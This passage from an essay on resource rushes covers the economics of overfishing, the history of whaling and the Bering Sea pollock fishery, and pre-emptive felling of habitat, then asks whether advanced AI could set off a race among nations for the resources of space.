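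| Boats | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) | Stock, as share of unfished level | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 60% | £1.6 million |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | £1.5 million |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 20% | £0 |

A single owner of the fishing ground would send out 40 boats. A forty-first would catch 59 tonnes and make a £39,000 profit, but it would reduce each of the other boats' catches by a tonne, a combined loss of £40,000. Under open access, whoever sends the forty-first boat keeps the profit, while others bear the loss. More boats follow until there are 80, each catching just enough to cover its costs, and the total catch is a third smaller than with 40 boats.

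Lower running costs make overfishing worse. If the cost of running a boat fell to £10,000, more boats would join until there were 90, and the total catch would fall to 900 tonnes.

Crowding of this kind is likely under open access, but not under every set of assumptions. Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, modelled fishers who plan ahead and whose costs rise as fish become scarce. When boats could enter and leave, he found several possible long-run outcomes under both competition and cooperation, so he could not say that competition always leads to too many boats and too few fish.

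### The fish war

Fleets that plan ahead can still overfish. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that share one fish stock. Each country cares about future catches and knows that the other does too.

The model assumes that next year's stock is the square root of what the fleets leave in the sea this year (a growth exponent of 0.5), with the unfished stock set at 1. If the fleets leave 0.25, for example, the stock grows back to 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now. The value of an extra fish to a country is 1 divided by the size of its catch, so it is worth less to a country that already has many.

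Start with a sole owner who has a stock x and leaves s. Leaving slightly more adds 0.5/√s times as much to next year's stock, √s. She has the balance right when an extra fish is worth the same in either year:

1 ÷ (catch now) = 0.9 × (0.5/√s) × 1 ÷ (catch next year)

If she catches the same share of the stock every year, the two catches are in proportion to the two stocks, x and √s. The equation then becomes 1/x = 0.45/s, so she leaves s = 0.45x, or 45 per cent of the stock. The stock stops changing when √(0.45x) = x, which gives x = 0.45, or 45 per cent of its unfished level.

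Now suppose two fleets each take a share g of the stock, leaving 1 − 2g. A fleet that leaves an extra fish no longer gets the full benefit, because its rival will take a share g of the growth. So the fleets together leave 0.45 × (1 − g) of the stock. Setting the two expressions equal gives g = 0.55 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.355. The fleets leave 29 per cent of the stock, and by the same reasoning as before, the stock settles at 0.29.

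Two rival fleets leave fewer fish in the sea than a sole owner does, and they also catch less in the long run, about 0.21 a year between them compared with about 0.25. With four fleets the stock would settle at 0.17, and with ten at 0.08.

Rivals may do better if they can punish one another. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, extended the model to fleets that respond to past behaviour. Suppose two fleets agree to fish as a sole owner would, and to return to the fish war permanently if either cheats. A fleet that cheated would take 40 per cent of the stock instead of 27.5 per cent for one season, but would then have a smaller stock to fish. With the figures used here, cheating would leave a fleet worse off. The agreement works only if each fleet can see what the other catches and no third fleet can join in.

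### Whales under a shared limit

Whaling companies in the Antarctic made agreements of this kind, and newcomers helped to break them. Sidney Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* follows the negotiations from the 1920s. Holt was a fisheries biologist who advised the International Whaling Commission and later campaigned against whaling, but most of his account rests on company and government records.

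At first whalers needed a harbour where they could cut up the carcasses. The best harbours were on islands that Britain claimed, so Britain could limit the number of licences and charge for them. In the mid-1920s Norwegian companies began to use factory ships with a ramp, which could haul a whale aboard in the open ocean. Britain's licence fees encouraged the change, because companies didn't have to pay them on the high seas.

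In the 1927–28 season 17 factory ships took 14,000 whales. Three seasons later 41 ships took more than 40,000, and the price of whale oil fell from £25 a barrel to £12. The companies responded in 1932 by giving each expedition a quota that it could sell, so that owners of old ships could take the money and stop whaling. The agreement cut catches by about a third from their peak. It was meant mainly to raise the price of oil, and it depended on British and Norwegian companies being almost the only whalers in the Antarctic. Unilever, which was both the largest buyer of the oil and a whaling company, broke with the other companies during the second year. Japan and Germany then sent their own fleets.

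| | 1933–34 | 1938–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory ships | 19 | 34 |
| Catcher boats | 114 | 270 |
| Average power of a catcher (horsepower) | 880 | 1,139 |
| Catch (blue-whale units) | 19,861 | 20,271 |

The fleets tripled their total engine power but caught only 2 per cent more. The catch per catcher boat fell from 174 units in the earlier season to 75 in the later one.

The blue-whale unit came from the whaling companies' quotas. It counted whales by the oil they yielded, so one blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A limit in these units capped oil production but protected no particular species. However rare blue whales had become, a crew that found one could fill as much of the quota with a single chase as it would by catching two fin whales.

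In 1938, governments discussed dividing up the catch. Britain wanted a total limit with a share for each country, but the United States refused national shares on principle, and Norway also opposed them. The United States took as its model an agreement on Pacific halibut that had no national shares. Holt notes that this agreement later led to disastrous overinvestment in boats.

During the Second World War, H. K. Salvesen, chairman of the main British whaling company, urged his government to drop the pre-war agreements, catch as much as possible in the first seasons of peace and conserve whales later. Governments instead agreed in 1944 to limit the catch to 16,000 units. They expected the surviving ships could not catch that many in the first season, but they wanted a limit in place before companies built new ships.

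After the war the limit applied to all the fleets together. Expeditions reported their catches, and when the total came near 16,000 units, officials announced a closing date. Each expedition kept whatever it had caught by then, so the companies bought more and faster catchers. The whaling season shrank from nearly four months just after the war to about two by the mid-1950s. *Antarctic Whaling*, a newspaper report from January 1953, counts sixteen floating expeditions from seven countries competing for the 16,000 units.

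As in the Oklahoma runs, the companies wasted money on speed, since the fleets would have caught about 16,000 units even in a slower season. Whale stocks declined because the limit was too high and the commission lowered it too slowly. Statistics Norway records a cut from 15,000 units to only 14,500 for the 1956–57 season.

Serious talks on national shares of the whale catch began in 1958, and the five countries still sending fleets had agreed on them by the 1962–63 season. The shares removed the reason to race, but by then the fleets could hardly find enough whales to fill their shares. The table uses Statistics Norway's figures.

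| Season | Limit (blue-whale units) | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963–64 | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964–65 | 8,000 | 6,986 |
| 1965–66 | 4,500 | 4,091 |
| 1966–67 | 3,500 | 3,512 |
| 1967–68 | 3,200 | 2,804 |
| 1968–69 | 3,200 | 2,473 |
| 1969–70 | 2,700 | 2,477 |

The catch fell short of the limit in seven of the eight seasons. A limit that boats can't reach does nothing to restrain them.

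### Claims to 200 nautical miles

Coastal states had meanwhile begun to claim more of the sea. Until the Second World War, most controlled only a narrow strip, often three miles wide. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed control out to 200 nautical miles, Chile partly to protect its whaling industry from foreign factory ships. Iceland moved its fishing limit outward in steps and reached 200 miles in 1975, after repeated clashes with British trawlers. In 1976 the United States passed a law to take control of fishing out to 200 miles, and within a few years many other countries had done the same. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, confirmed these "exclusive economic zones".

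Many governments claimed waters that they had no fleet to fish, because they expected foreign boats to empty them. Claiming a zone also lets a poor country earn money from fish it can't catch, by selling licences to foreign fleets.

However, an exclusive claim does not guarantee restraint. Canada's northern cod stock had collapsed by 1992, mostly inside the Canadian zone, after Canada replaced many of the foreign trawlers with its own boats.

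The zones also pushed fleets onto the high seas. Japanese, Polish and South Korean trawlers had long fished off Alaska. During the 1980s the United States reserved more and more of the fish in its zone for American boats, leaving foreign companies with large trawlers and nowhere to use them. It made more sense to send the ships to waters that no country controlled than to sell them for little or nothing. The American and Soviet zones left a pocket of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea, which fishermen called the Donut Hole.

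### Pollock in the Donut Hole

The fleets went there for walleye pollock, a relative of cod used in fish fingers and imitation crab. According to Dunlap, China, Japan, Poland and South Korea fished it in the Bering Sea before 1989. NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, has published catch figures and an estimate of the stock.

| Year | Catch in the Donut Hole (tonnes) | Estimated stock (tonnes) |
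|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,200 | – |
| 1986 | 1,039,800 | – |
| 1988 | 1,395,900 | 3,993,000 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 | 3,473,000 |
| 1991 | 293,400 | 2,138,000 |
| 1992 | 10,000 | 1,480,000 |
| 2000 | 0 | 450,000 |
| 2009 | 0 | 183,000 |

The fleets caught about 7 million tonnes between 1984 and 1992. In 1989 they took 42 per cent of the estimated stock.

The stock figures are rough because scientists surveyed the pollock near Bogoslof Island, in American waters, and assumed that these were 60 per cent of all the pollock in the deep basin, including the Donut Hole. Boats took another 918,000 tonnes around Bogoslof between 1987 and 1991, so fishing inside the American zone is partly to blame for the depletion.

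Talks on a limit began in 1991. At the end of that year, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that American officials feared the fish would be gone before anyone agreed on a plan. The catch for the first half of 1991 was 170,150 tonnes, less than half that of the same months in 1990, so the talks don't seem to have set off a last rush. By then the fleets were struggling to find enough fish to make the trip worthwhile.

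The countries agreed in 1992 to stop fishing in the Donut Hole, when little was left to catch. China, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed a convention in June 1994, and Japan and Poland were expected to follow. The convention, reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, requires boats that fish for pollock there to carry an observer, and its members to share their boats' positions by satellite in real time. A state could therefore check what its rivals were doing, as fleets must in Cave's version of the fish war. The Anchorage Daily News (2015) described the agreement as a forerunner of the Arctic states' promise to keep their boats out of the central Arctic Ocean.

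The pollock did not recover after fishing stopped. Countries have sent trial expeditions to check, including three South Korean boats that searched the area for about a week in the summer of 2006 and caught one fish. *An Empty Donut Hole*, a history of the fishery, calls this the most spectacular fishery collapse in North American history, far larger than that of the northern cod. It attributes the collapse mainly to overfishing but says scientists still do not know how the Donut Hole pollock were related to other stocks.

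Boats in the eastern Bering Sea, inside the American zone, took between 0.8 and 1.5 million tonnes of pollock every year from 1977 to 2009. The United States set a quota there, and the fishery survived. The comparison isn't exact, because the eastern stock lives on a broad, shallow shelf and may be more productive.

### The high seas today

The high seas still cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean but provide only a small share of the world's catch, mostly tuna and squid. Regional bodies of coastal states and countries with distant-water fleets set limits for many stocks, with widely varying results. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization judged in 2025 that about a third of the world's assessed marine stocks were overfished. It found that most of the main tuna stocks were in good condition, but fewer than a third of deep-sea stocks were. The condition of some high-seas squid is harder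 to judge, such as the squid caught just outside Argentina's zone, where hundreds of boats gather each year and no regional body manages the catch.

Tuna are a counterexample to the fish war, because many countries catch them, yet several stocks have recovered. Tuna spend much of their time inside national zones, so coastal states have some power to make fleets comply.

Subsidies keep many of the distant-water boats working, and in the example above they would have the same effect as the fall in costs from £20,000 to £10,000. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in September 2025 bans subsidies for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates, but it binds only the countries that have accepted it.

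Governments adopted a separate treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction in June 2023. It came into force on 17 January 2026, after sixty countries had ratified it. The United States had signed but not ratified. Members can create protected areas on the high seas, by a three-quarters vote if they can't reach consensus, and must assess the environmental effects of new activities there. But the treaty doesn't set catch limits, and its members must not undermine the regional fisheries bodies. It doesn't bind countries that stay out, so a protected area would work only to the extent that the main fishing nations joined.

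### The Phoenix Islands closure

A protected area takes years to negotiate, so crews can learn of it well before it closes to fishing. The fish war model suggests they may fish harder in the meantime. In the model, fleets leave fish in the sea only because they hope to catch them or their offspring later, so if the ground is about to close for good, each fleet does best to take all it can. A sole owner would go from taking 55 per cent of the stock to taking all of it. Two rivals would go from a combined 71 per cent to all of it, and ten rivals from 92 per cent. An announced closure should therefore increase the catch most where crews had been holding back the most, and hardly at all under pure open access.

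*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a jump at the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a reserve about the size of California in the central Pacific. The reserve lies inside the exclusive economic zone of Kiribati, an island state, so it is not part of the high seas. Kiribati closed it to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The researchers used Google search records to date the first public sign of a full closure to 1 September 2013.

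They counted fishing hours from satellite data that track individual vessels. They compared the future reserve with the waters around the Line and Gilbert Islands, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, which also belong to Kiribati and have the same kinds of tuna. Fishing in the two areas followed nearly the same path from January 2012 to August 2013, then rose in the future reserve but not in the comparison area. The extra fishing amounted to a 130 per cent increase, which took the first year and a half of the ban to offset. They measured hours of fishing, so the size of the extra catch is unknown.

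Something other than the closure could have drawn boats to the Phoenix Islands in 2014. Tuna follow warm water, for instance, but the result hardly changed when McDermott and colleagues controlled for sea temperature and time of year. They could not observe the number of fish or ask the captains what they expected.

Under open access, boats should already have been fishing until there was nothing left to gain, so a surge needs explaining. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the fishery may still have been adjusting, with more boats yet to arrive, or that the crews had something close to property rights. Kiribati sold access to its waters, and a regional scheme capped fishing days for one major type of tuna boat, though not for longline boats. Experienced crews also knew the area better than newcomers did. Most of the extra fishing was spread across fleets in proportion to their earlier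 presence, and South Korean boats fished the most by a wide margin both before and after the news. This pattern fits the property-rights explanation.

They also estimated that if every region set aside 30 per cent of its waters and fleets reacted as they had at the Phoenix Islands, the share of the world's fisheries that are fished too heavily would temporarily rise from 65 to 72 per cent. This global estimate is weakly supported because it relies on one reserve, and the surge in fishing could well be smaller on the high seas, where crews have less to protect.

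Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found no such surge before a closure off the north-eastern United States. President Obama created the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts protected area on 15 September 2016, and most commercial fishing there had to stop by 14 November. Tuna boats appeared inside the area during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But they were just as active immediately outside it, which suggests that tuna were plentiful in the region that autumn. The squid and mackerel boats were out of season and did not come.

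This null result is weak evidence about places that fleets value. Less than 1 per cent of the fishing by the fleets Lynham studied had taken place inside the area before the closure, so the crews stood to lose almost nothing. They did not rush back when President Trump reopened the area in June 2020. They also had only two months' notice of the closure, compared with sixteen at the Phoenix Islands.

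McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening the period between proposing a reserve and closing it to fishing. The 2023 treaty gives fleets plenty of warning, because a proposal must go through consultations and review by a scientific body before the vote, and a decision takes effect 120 days later. The treaty's members can adopt emergency measures faster, but only when there is a threat of serious harm.

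### Felling trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Researchers have studied announced limits more closely on land, where owners have secure rights and so have more to lose. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South, usually ones more than 70 years old. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a landowner may not damage the habitat of woodpeckers living on his land, but he may fell his trees freely if none live there. An owner of maturing pines near a colony could therefore expect a restriction and avoid it by felling early.

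Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, estimate that providing for one woodpecker colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. They followed 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and counted the colonies near each. Owners felled 385 of the plots. Allowing for the age and value of the timber, they estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being felled if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171, as in the areas where the birds were most common. Owners in those areas also felled their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier on average.

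A small average change can hide a large change by a few people. If one owner in ten cut his trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would fall by only three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became well known for fighting the rules, reduced his cutting age from 80 years to 40.

The statistical evidence is moderate. The effect of colonies within 10 or 15 miles is about twice its standard error, near the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect of colonies within five miles does not reach it. Lueck and Michael point out that some of the closest plots may already have had woodpeckers, so their owners could no longer fell the trees.

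Other studies found partly similar results. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the birds were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found the response among timber companies but not among other private owners.

The pattern then faded, and Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in North Carolina in the 1990s. They also found that the same law reduced felling in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, home of the protected northern spotted owl. Managers of public forests don't lose their own money when they leave trees standing, so they have no reason to fell them early.

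The rules for private owners had also become milder. In 1992 the government drafted new guidelines that halved the area of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony. From 1995 an owner could join the Safe Harbor programme, agreeing to protect the birds he already had in return for a government promise not to restrict him further if more arrived. Owners who joined had nothing to gain by felling early. The effect faded at around the time of these changes, although timber prices and much else changed in those years too.

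## Would advanced AI set off a rush for resources in space?

Bringing cargo home from an asteroid today costs more than the cargo is worth, as it did from Uganda in 1893. Some writers expect advanced AI to change that within a few years. They predict that governments and companies will see the change coming and race to claim the energy and materials of the solar system, and later those of other stars.

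### From faster research to a race

The argument comes mostly from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and starts with AI that can do research. They estimate that making a century of progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, allowing for discoveries getting harder to make and researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

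MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that industry would grow without human workers. Machines do much of the work in factories, but people run and repair them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people. If AI replaced the supervisors and robots replaced the manual workers, factories could build more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", and they expect growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the early robots.

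A rush would also require cheap access to space, and launch prices began falling without advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, sending a kilogram into space cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX hopes to bring the price down to about $10 with reusable rockets. But cheap launches only get cargo to orbit. The Space Review's *Beyond launch* describes the engines that move spacecraft after launch as a major remaining obstacle.

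Rivals must then see the opportunity coming, and some governments already act as if they do. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, registers the orbits and radio frequencies that satellites will use. GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* describes countries filing plans for enormous fleets of satellites to reserve places in low orbit or to sell them. Like the £1 stake in the land example, a filing costs far less than using the place it reserves. The union cancels a filing if the country puts nothing into orbit within seven years, a mild version of the rule that Australian miners had to work their claims.

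Finally, whoever arrives first must gain something lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the solar system to the lands that Russia conquered between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. These conquests expanded Russia's territory 50-fold, and they attribute much of modern Russia's power to that land. In space, a country might gain a similar advantage without fighting, by taking materials that nobody yet owned. Other countries could then be unable to resist it, even if they were richer than before.

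If all of this is right, a government that waits risks losing out if others don't. If the gain from going alone were large enough, each government would do better by rushing even if it trusted the others to wait. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a game of trust, and reassurance couldn't solve it.

If each step of a five-step argument had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have only about a one-in-three chance of holding. But a rush could start even if the argument were wrong, because contenders only have to believe it. French merchants and railway promoters wanted the West African savannah partly for gold that did not exist.

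### Earth, the Sun and the stars

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, divides the competition into three stages. In the first, a contest for Earth, one power might take control through the most capable AI or through machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody did, the powers would compete for the solar system, above all for the Sun's energy. If several ended up sharing the solar system, they would compete for the rest of the galaxy.

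The Sun is the main prize in the solar system because it gives off so much energy. About one part in two billion of its light reaches Earth, and humanity uses energy equal to roughly 0.01 per cent of that. The Sun's whole output is therefore about 20 trillion times what people use now. Capturing a large part of it would require a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, an arrangement known as a Dyson swarm after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

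Stone guesses that the contest for Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the solar system about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the stars, because the contests are connected. A power that sent a ship to the nearest star before it controlled much of the Sun's energy would have to rely on rockets, and the trip could easily take a century. A rival that stayed behind and built solar collectors could launch faster ships later, and might be able to interfere with the one already on its way.

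He thinks building a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending on when AI becomes powerful enough, and would take 20 to 60 years. He calls the building time a subjective estimate. It draws on his unpublished reworking of a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who imagined taking Mercury apart for its materials.

### How much a head start is worth

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, mining takes 31 years, but machines extract 99 per cent of the material in the last four, because each batch of collectors powers the construction of a larger one. This kind of growth is the main reason to expect a first-mover advantage in the solar system.

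Suppose two powers have collectors that double every year, and both keep building until the best places around the Sun are full. If A starts one year before B, it always has twice as many collectors and ends up with two-thirds of the places. If it starts five years earlier, it has 32 times as many and ends up with 97 per cent. Their shares depend on how many doublings fit into the head start. If the collectors doubled every month, a five-month head start would have the same effect as five years does here.

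Stone's figures imply that a pioneer's collecting area would double about every eight months, growing to about 80 times its original size after four years. If the pioneer spent $500 million at the start, a latecomer using the same methods would then need to spend $40 billion to catch up.

These calculations assume that the latecomer waits years and then copies the pioneer's machines. A rival that understood the calculations would start at nearly the same time, so the lead would be tiny. A latecomer might also have better machines. If B started five years after A but its collectors doubled every nine months instead of every twelve, it would catch up in year 20 and have three times as many by year 25. So a head start decides the outcome only if the places fill up before anyone can improve on the pioneer's design.

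Being early brings other advantages. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, senior research fellow Tom Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack listed several, including scarce orbital positions, more chances to test and improve a design, experience with robots in space, and materials that don't have to be launched from Earth. Position matters partly because solar collectors closer to the Sun shade the ones behind them. The materials may matter most, because a company that makes its steel and fuel from an asteroid avoids the cost of launching them, which a newcomer still has to pay.

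### Who can get there

Parrack and Davidson also discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once it is regularly flying Starship, its new rocket and the largest ever made.

Independent figures are lower because they count what has already gone up. Calculations led by Alessio Terzi, an economist at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), put SpaceX's share of everything sent into space in 2025 at about 75 per cent. The East India Company had a similar share of the shipping between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. The school's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), published a week before Terzi's figure, put SpaceX's current share at nearly 80 per cent. *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026) ("An anomaly in the matrix"), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives about the same share for the year to mid-October, or nearly 2,000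 of 2,400 tonnes.

At that pace SpaceX would launch about 2,500 tonnes in a full year and everybody else about 500. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, a flight every week would raise the company's share to 94 per cent, and about a flight a day would raise it to 99 per cent. Forethought's figure therefore depends on a schedule like the one in Aviation Week's *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*, and on nobody else, particularly China, soon building a comparable rocket.

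The satellite industry may be expecting too much of Starship. Dallas Kasaboski, an analyst at the consultancy Analysys Mason, writes in *SpaceX's Starship* (2026) that its effect on the frequency and price of launches "will be less than anticipated". That matters for businesses that can't exist without cheap launches. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, data centres in orbit make sense only if Starship brings launch costs down towards $100 per kilogram or below.

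A leading power might also try to stop others from following it. Parrack and Davidson considered whether the United States could use its lead to lock rivals out of space and how the rivals might fight back. They also asked whether a power that dominated space could break nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear states from attacking one another. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it.

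One worry is that debris in orbit could trap everyone else on Earth after a pioneer had left. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a self-described rough research note, finds this unlikely. Repeated satellite collisions could make the most useful orbits very expensive to operate in, but a rocket leaving Earth passes through them in minutes. Spreading debris on purpose would be worse, but probably still wouldn't make leaving Earth impractical. Forethought's shorter version, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, leaves open the possibility that a leading power could find a better way to keep others out.

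### Whether the contest would get that far

Davidson suspects that growth on Earth could decide which power comes out ahead before anyone needs resources from space, though he says he may be wrong. A growing economy can pay for more research, which makes it grow faster still. A power that started with more than half the world's resources and did not trade would therefore pull further ahead each year.

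One power could far outgrow another without leaving Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would increase the world's energy supply 100-fold. If two powers start out equal, but one doubles its output every year and the other every eighteen months, the faster one grows 100-fold in under seven years, while the slower one grows about 21-fold. The leader is then almost five times as large, and neither has expanded beyond Earth.

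Stone accepts that this might happen, but replies that a power falling behind on Earth could invest in space early and overtake the leader, because growth on Earth must eventually slow down. Heat is one limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fusion power stations producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Davidson's example suggests that one power could become dominant before reaching such limits if growth rates differed much between powers. If the main rivals grew at about the same rate, the leader on Earth might still have serious competitors when space became worth claiming.

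Abundance could also weaken the motive to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that decision-makers who knew how much everyone stood to gain might care less about a slightly bigger share. For example, a government might value each doubling of its energy supply equally. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output would take about 44 doublings, and going to half the output would take 43. If losing a fight for the other half meant staying at today's level, the government should fight only if it were more than 97 per cent sure of winning.

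Many governments would probably consider half the Sun's energy enough for their citizens' comfort. But a government that wants to be stronger than its rival cares about its share, and half isn't enough if the rival can use the other half against it. Some people also want to fill as much of the universe as possible with the kind of life they value, so the second half is worth as much to them as the first. These people are the most likely to join a race.

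### Racing to other stars

Far more resources lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each. Small probes could carry instructions and machinery, rather than people, to build new settlements. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the probes would reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years.

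They calculate that the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to that speed. The launches would indeed take only about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. But the probes would also have to stop, and even one with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light would have to weigh 14 kilograms at launch for every kilogram brought to rest. That raises the total to a little over three minutes of output, and real engines would need far more. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, a power that controlled the Sun's energy could launch probes almost at once to claim billions of galaxies, long before anyone could use them.

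MacAskill and Moorhouse also think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily against later arrivals, so the original division might last indefinitely. Stone agrees about established settlements, guessing that a defender would need only about a fifth of the attacker's energy. But he thinks a new settlement would be vulnerable for its first twenty years or so. A pioneer who arrived only a few years before a rival might therefore lose the star.

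In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked how settlers would behave on a space frontier. He assumed that nobody can travel faster than light, but very little else about the settlers' technology or wishes. In his model, settlers arrive at an "oasis", a place with usable resources, and stay for a time before launching "seeds" to start new settlements elsewhere. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and far to send them.

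Hanson's prediction comes from a selection effect. In an invented example, stars lie ten light years apart along a line, and two groups of settlers start out together. The patient group spends 200 years at each star enjoying what it finds, then sends ships onward at half the speed of light, so each step takes 220 years. The hasty group spends 40 years at each star building ships that travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, so each step takes 52.5 years. The hasty group reaches the hundredth star after 5,250 years, when the patient group is still at the twenty-third. The patient settlers therefore find every star already taken.

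The settlers at the frontier are therefore descended from those who hurried, whatever most people back home preferred. They use the resources they find for speed and new seeds rather than for living well. This can happen even if nobody expects a rival, unlike in the racing model. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of settlers. His model predicts isolated places like Earth in large quiet regions with vast unused resources.

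How much of the commons settlers would use up as fuel depends on how much time the extra energy would save them. Accelerating a kilogram of matter to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes 1.3 times the energy contained in that matter, and accelerating it to 99 per cent takes 6.1 times. On a journey of ten light years, the higher speed saves one year. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes 21 times the energy in the matter and saves about another month. At such speeds, hitting a grain of dust could also destroy the ship.

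Settlers would thus soon reach a point where more energy added little useful speed, and the energy used would still be small compared with a star's output. They would probably waste more by sending far more seeds than necessary, or by leaving each star too soon to build anything worthwhile there. Hanson's prediction about who ends up at the frontier seems more secure than his prediction about how much they destroy on the way.

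A rush also depends on there being many independent groups, none of which can enforce a claim to a star it has not reached. A single power that controlled every launch could set a slower pace if it could make its own settlements follow the rules for thousands of years, for instance by building enforcement into each ship.

Such a power could spend a century thinking about what to do with the galaxies and lose almost nothing, because the expansion of the universe puts only a few of some 10 billion out of reach each year. Similarly, the secure owner of the £100 plot lost little by claiming it sixteen years late. The urgency to claim galaxies therefore comes almost entirely from rivals.

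### Jockeying before the division

Rivals might agree to divide up space by negotiation and still compete wastefully before the talks. If they expect each side's share to depend on its bargaining power, each has a reason to gain as much power as it can first. The space supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040, warns of this. Craven made a similar argument about the months before the Berlin Conference.

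Suppose two powers will divide something worth 100 in proportion to what each has spent on bargaining power. If each spends 25, each receives 50, for a net gain of 25, and neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Spending 26 would bring in just under 51, slightly too little to cover the extra 1, and spending 24 would lose slightly more than it saved. Yet if both had spent only 1, each would still have received 50 and kept 49. In this model, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, the two powers together spend half the value of the prize. With five equal powers, each spends 16, and together they spend 80 per cent of it.

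The real losses could be smaller, because some spending on bargaining power pays for useful things a country would want anyway, such as power stations. They could also be larger, because other kinds of spending are dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries willing to take shortcuts on AI safety could get ahead, and that more careful countries might then lower their own standards to keep up.

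This competition could start well before anyone can mine an asteroid. In their podcast for Forethought, Parrack and Davidson argue that American dominance in launches could shape a broad settlement between the United States and China even if no race in space takes place. Each government would bargain based on what it expected to happen if the talks failed. China would then have a reason to build rockets it might never need for mining, and the United States would have a reason to stay ahead.

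*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes dividing space equally among all living people, which would remove the reward for having a stronger army or a larger rocket fleet. But the rule helps only once the rival powers believe it will hold. Until then, the power with the most rockets has a reason to delay signing.

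## Where does the comparison with past rushes hold, and where does it fail?

Governments competed for position before the Berlin Conference and might do so again before a division of space, but other features of the old rushes may not carry over. The table compares eight features of those rushes with a race for space resources, assuming that advanced AI arrives and speeds up industry as well as research. The entries for space are judgements.

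| | Africa | Oklahoma | Fisheries | Space after advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden reach | Partly: quinine came a generation early and most railways came late | Yes: the law opened the land at a set hour | Partly: factory ships opened the ocean within a few years | Likely |
| Visible rivals | Yes, though governments misread them | Yes, at the starting line | Yes | Likely, unless one power gets far ahead |
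| A rule that rewards speed | Mostly: an early treaty counted for a lot | Yes | Yes: crews own only what they catch | Likely |
| Cheap claims before real control | Yes: treaties | Partly: a stake was cheap, but the settler had to live there | No, apart from the 200-mile zones | Doubtful, except in orbits near Earth |
| Early cheating | Some: agents went further than their governments allowed | Yes: the Sooners | Little: high-seas crews seldom had a start to wait for | Unknown |
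| Waste in racing | Some: rival garrisons and a near-war | Some, mostly over the best plots and town lots | Heavy: too many boats and too few fish | Unknown |
| Costs borne by outsiders | Severe, for Africans | Severe, for the Native nations | Moderate, for coastal states and later crews | Likely, mainly through exclusion |
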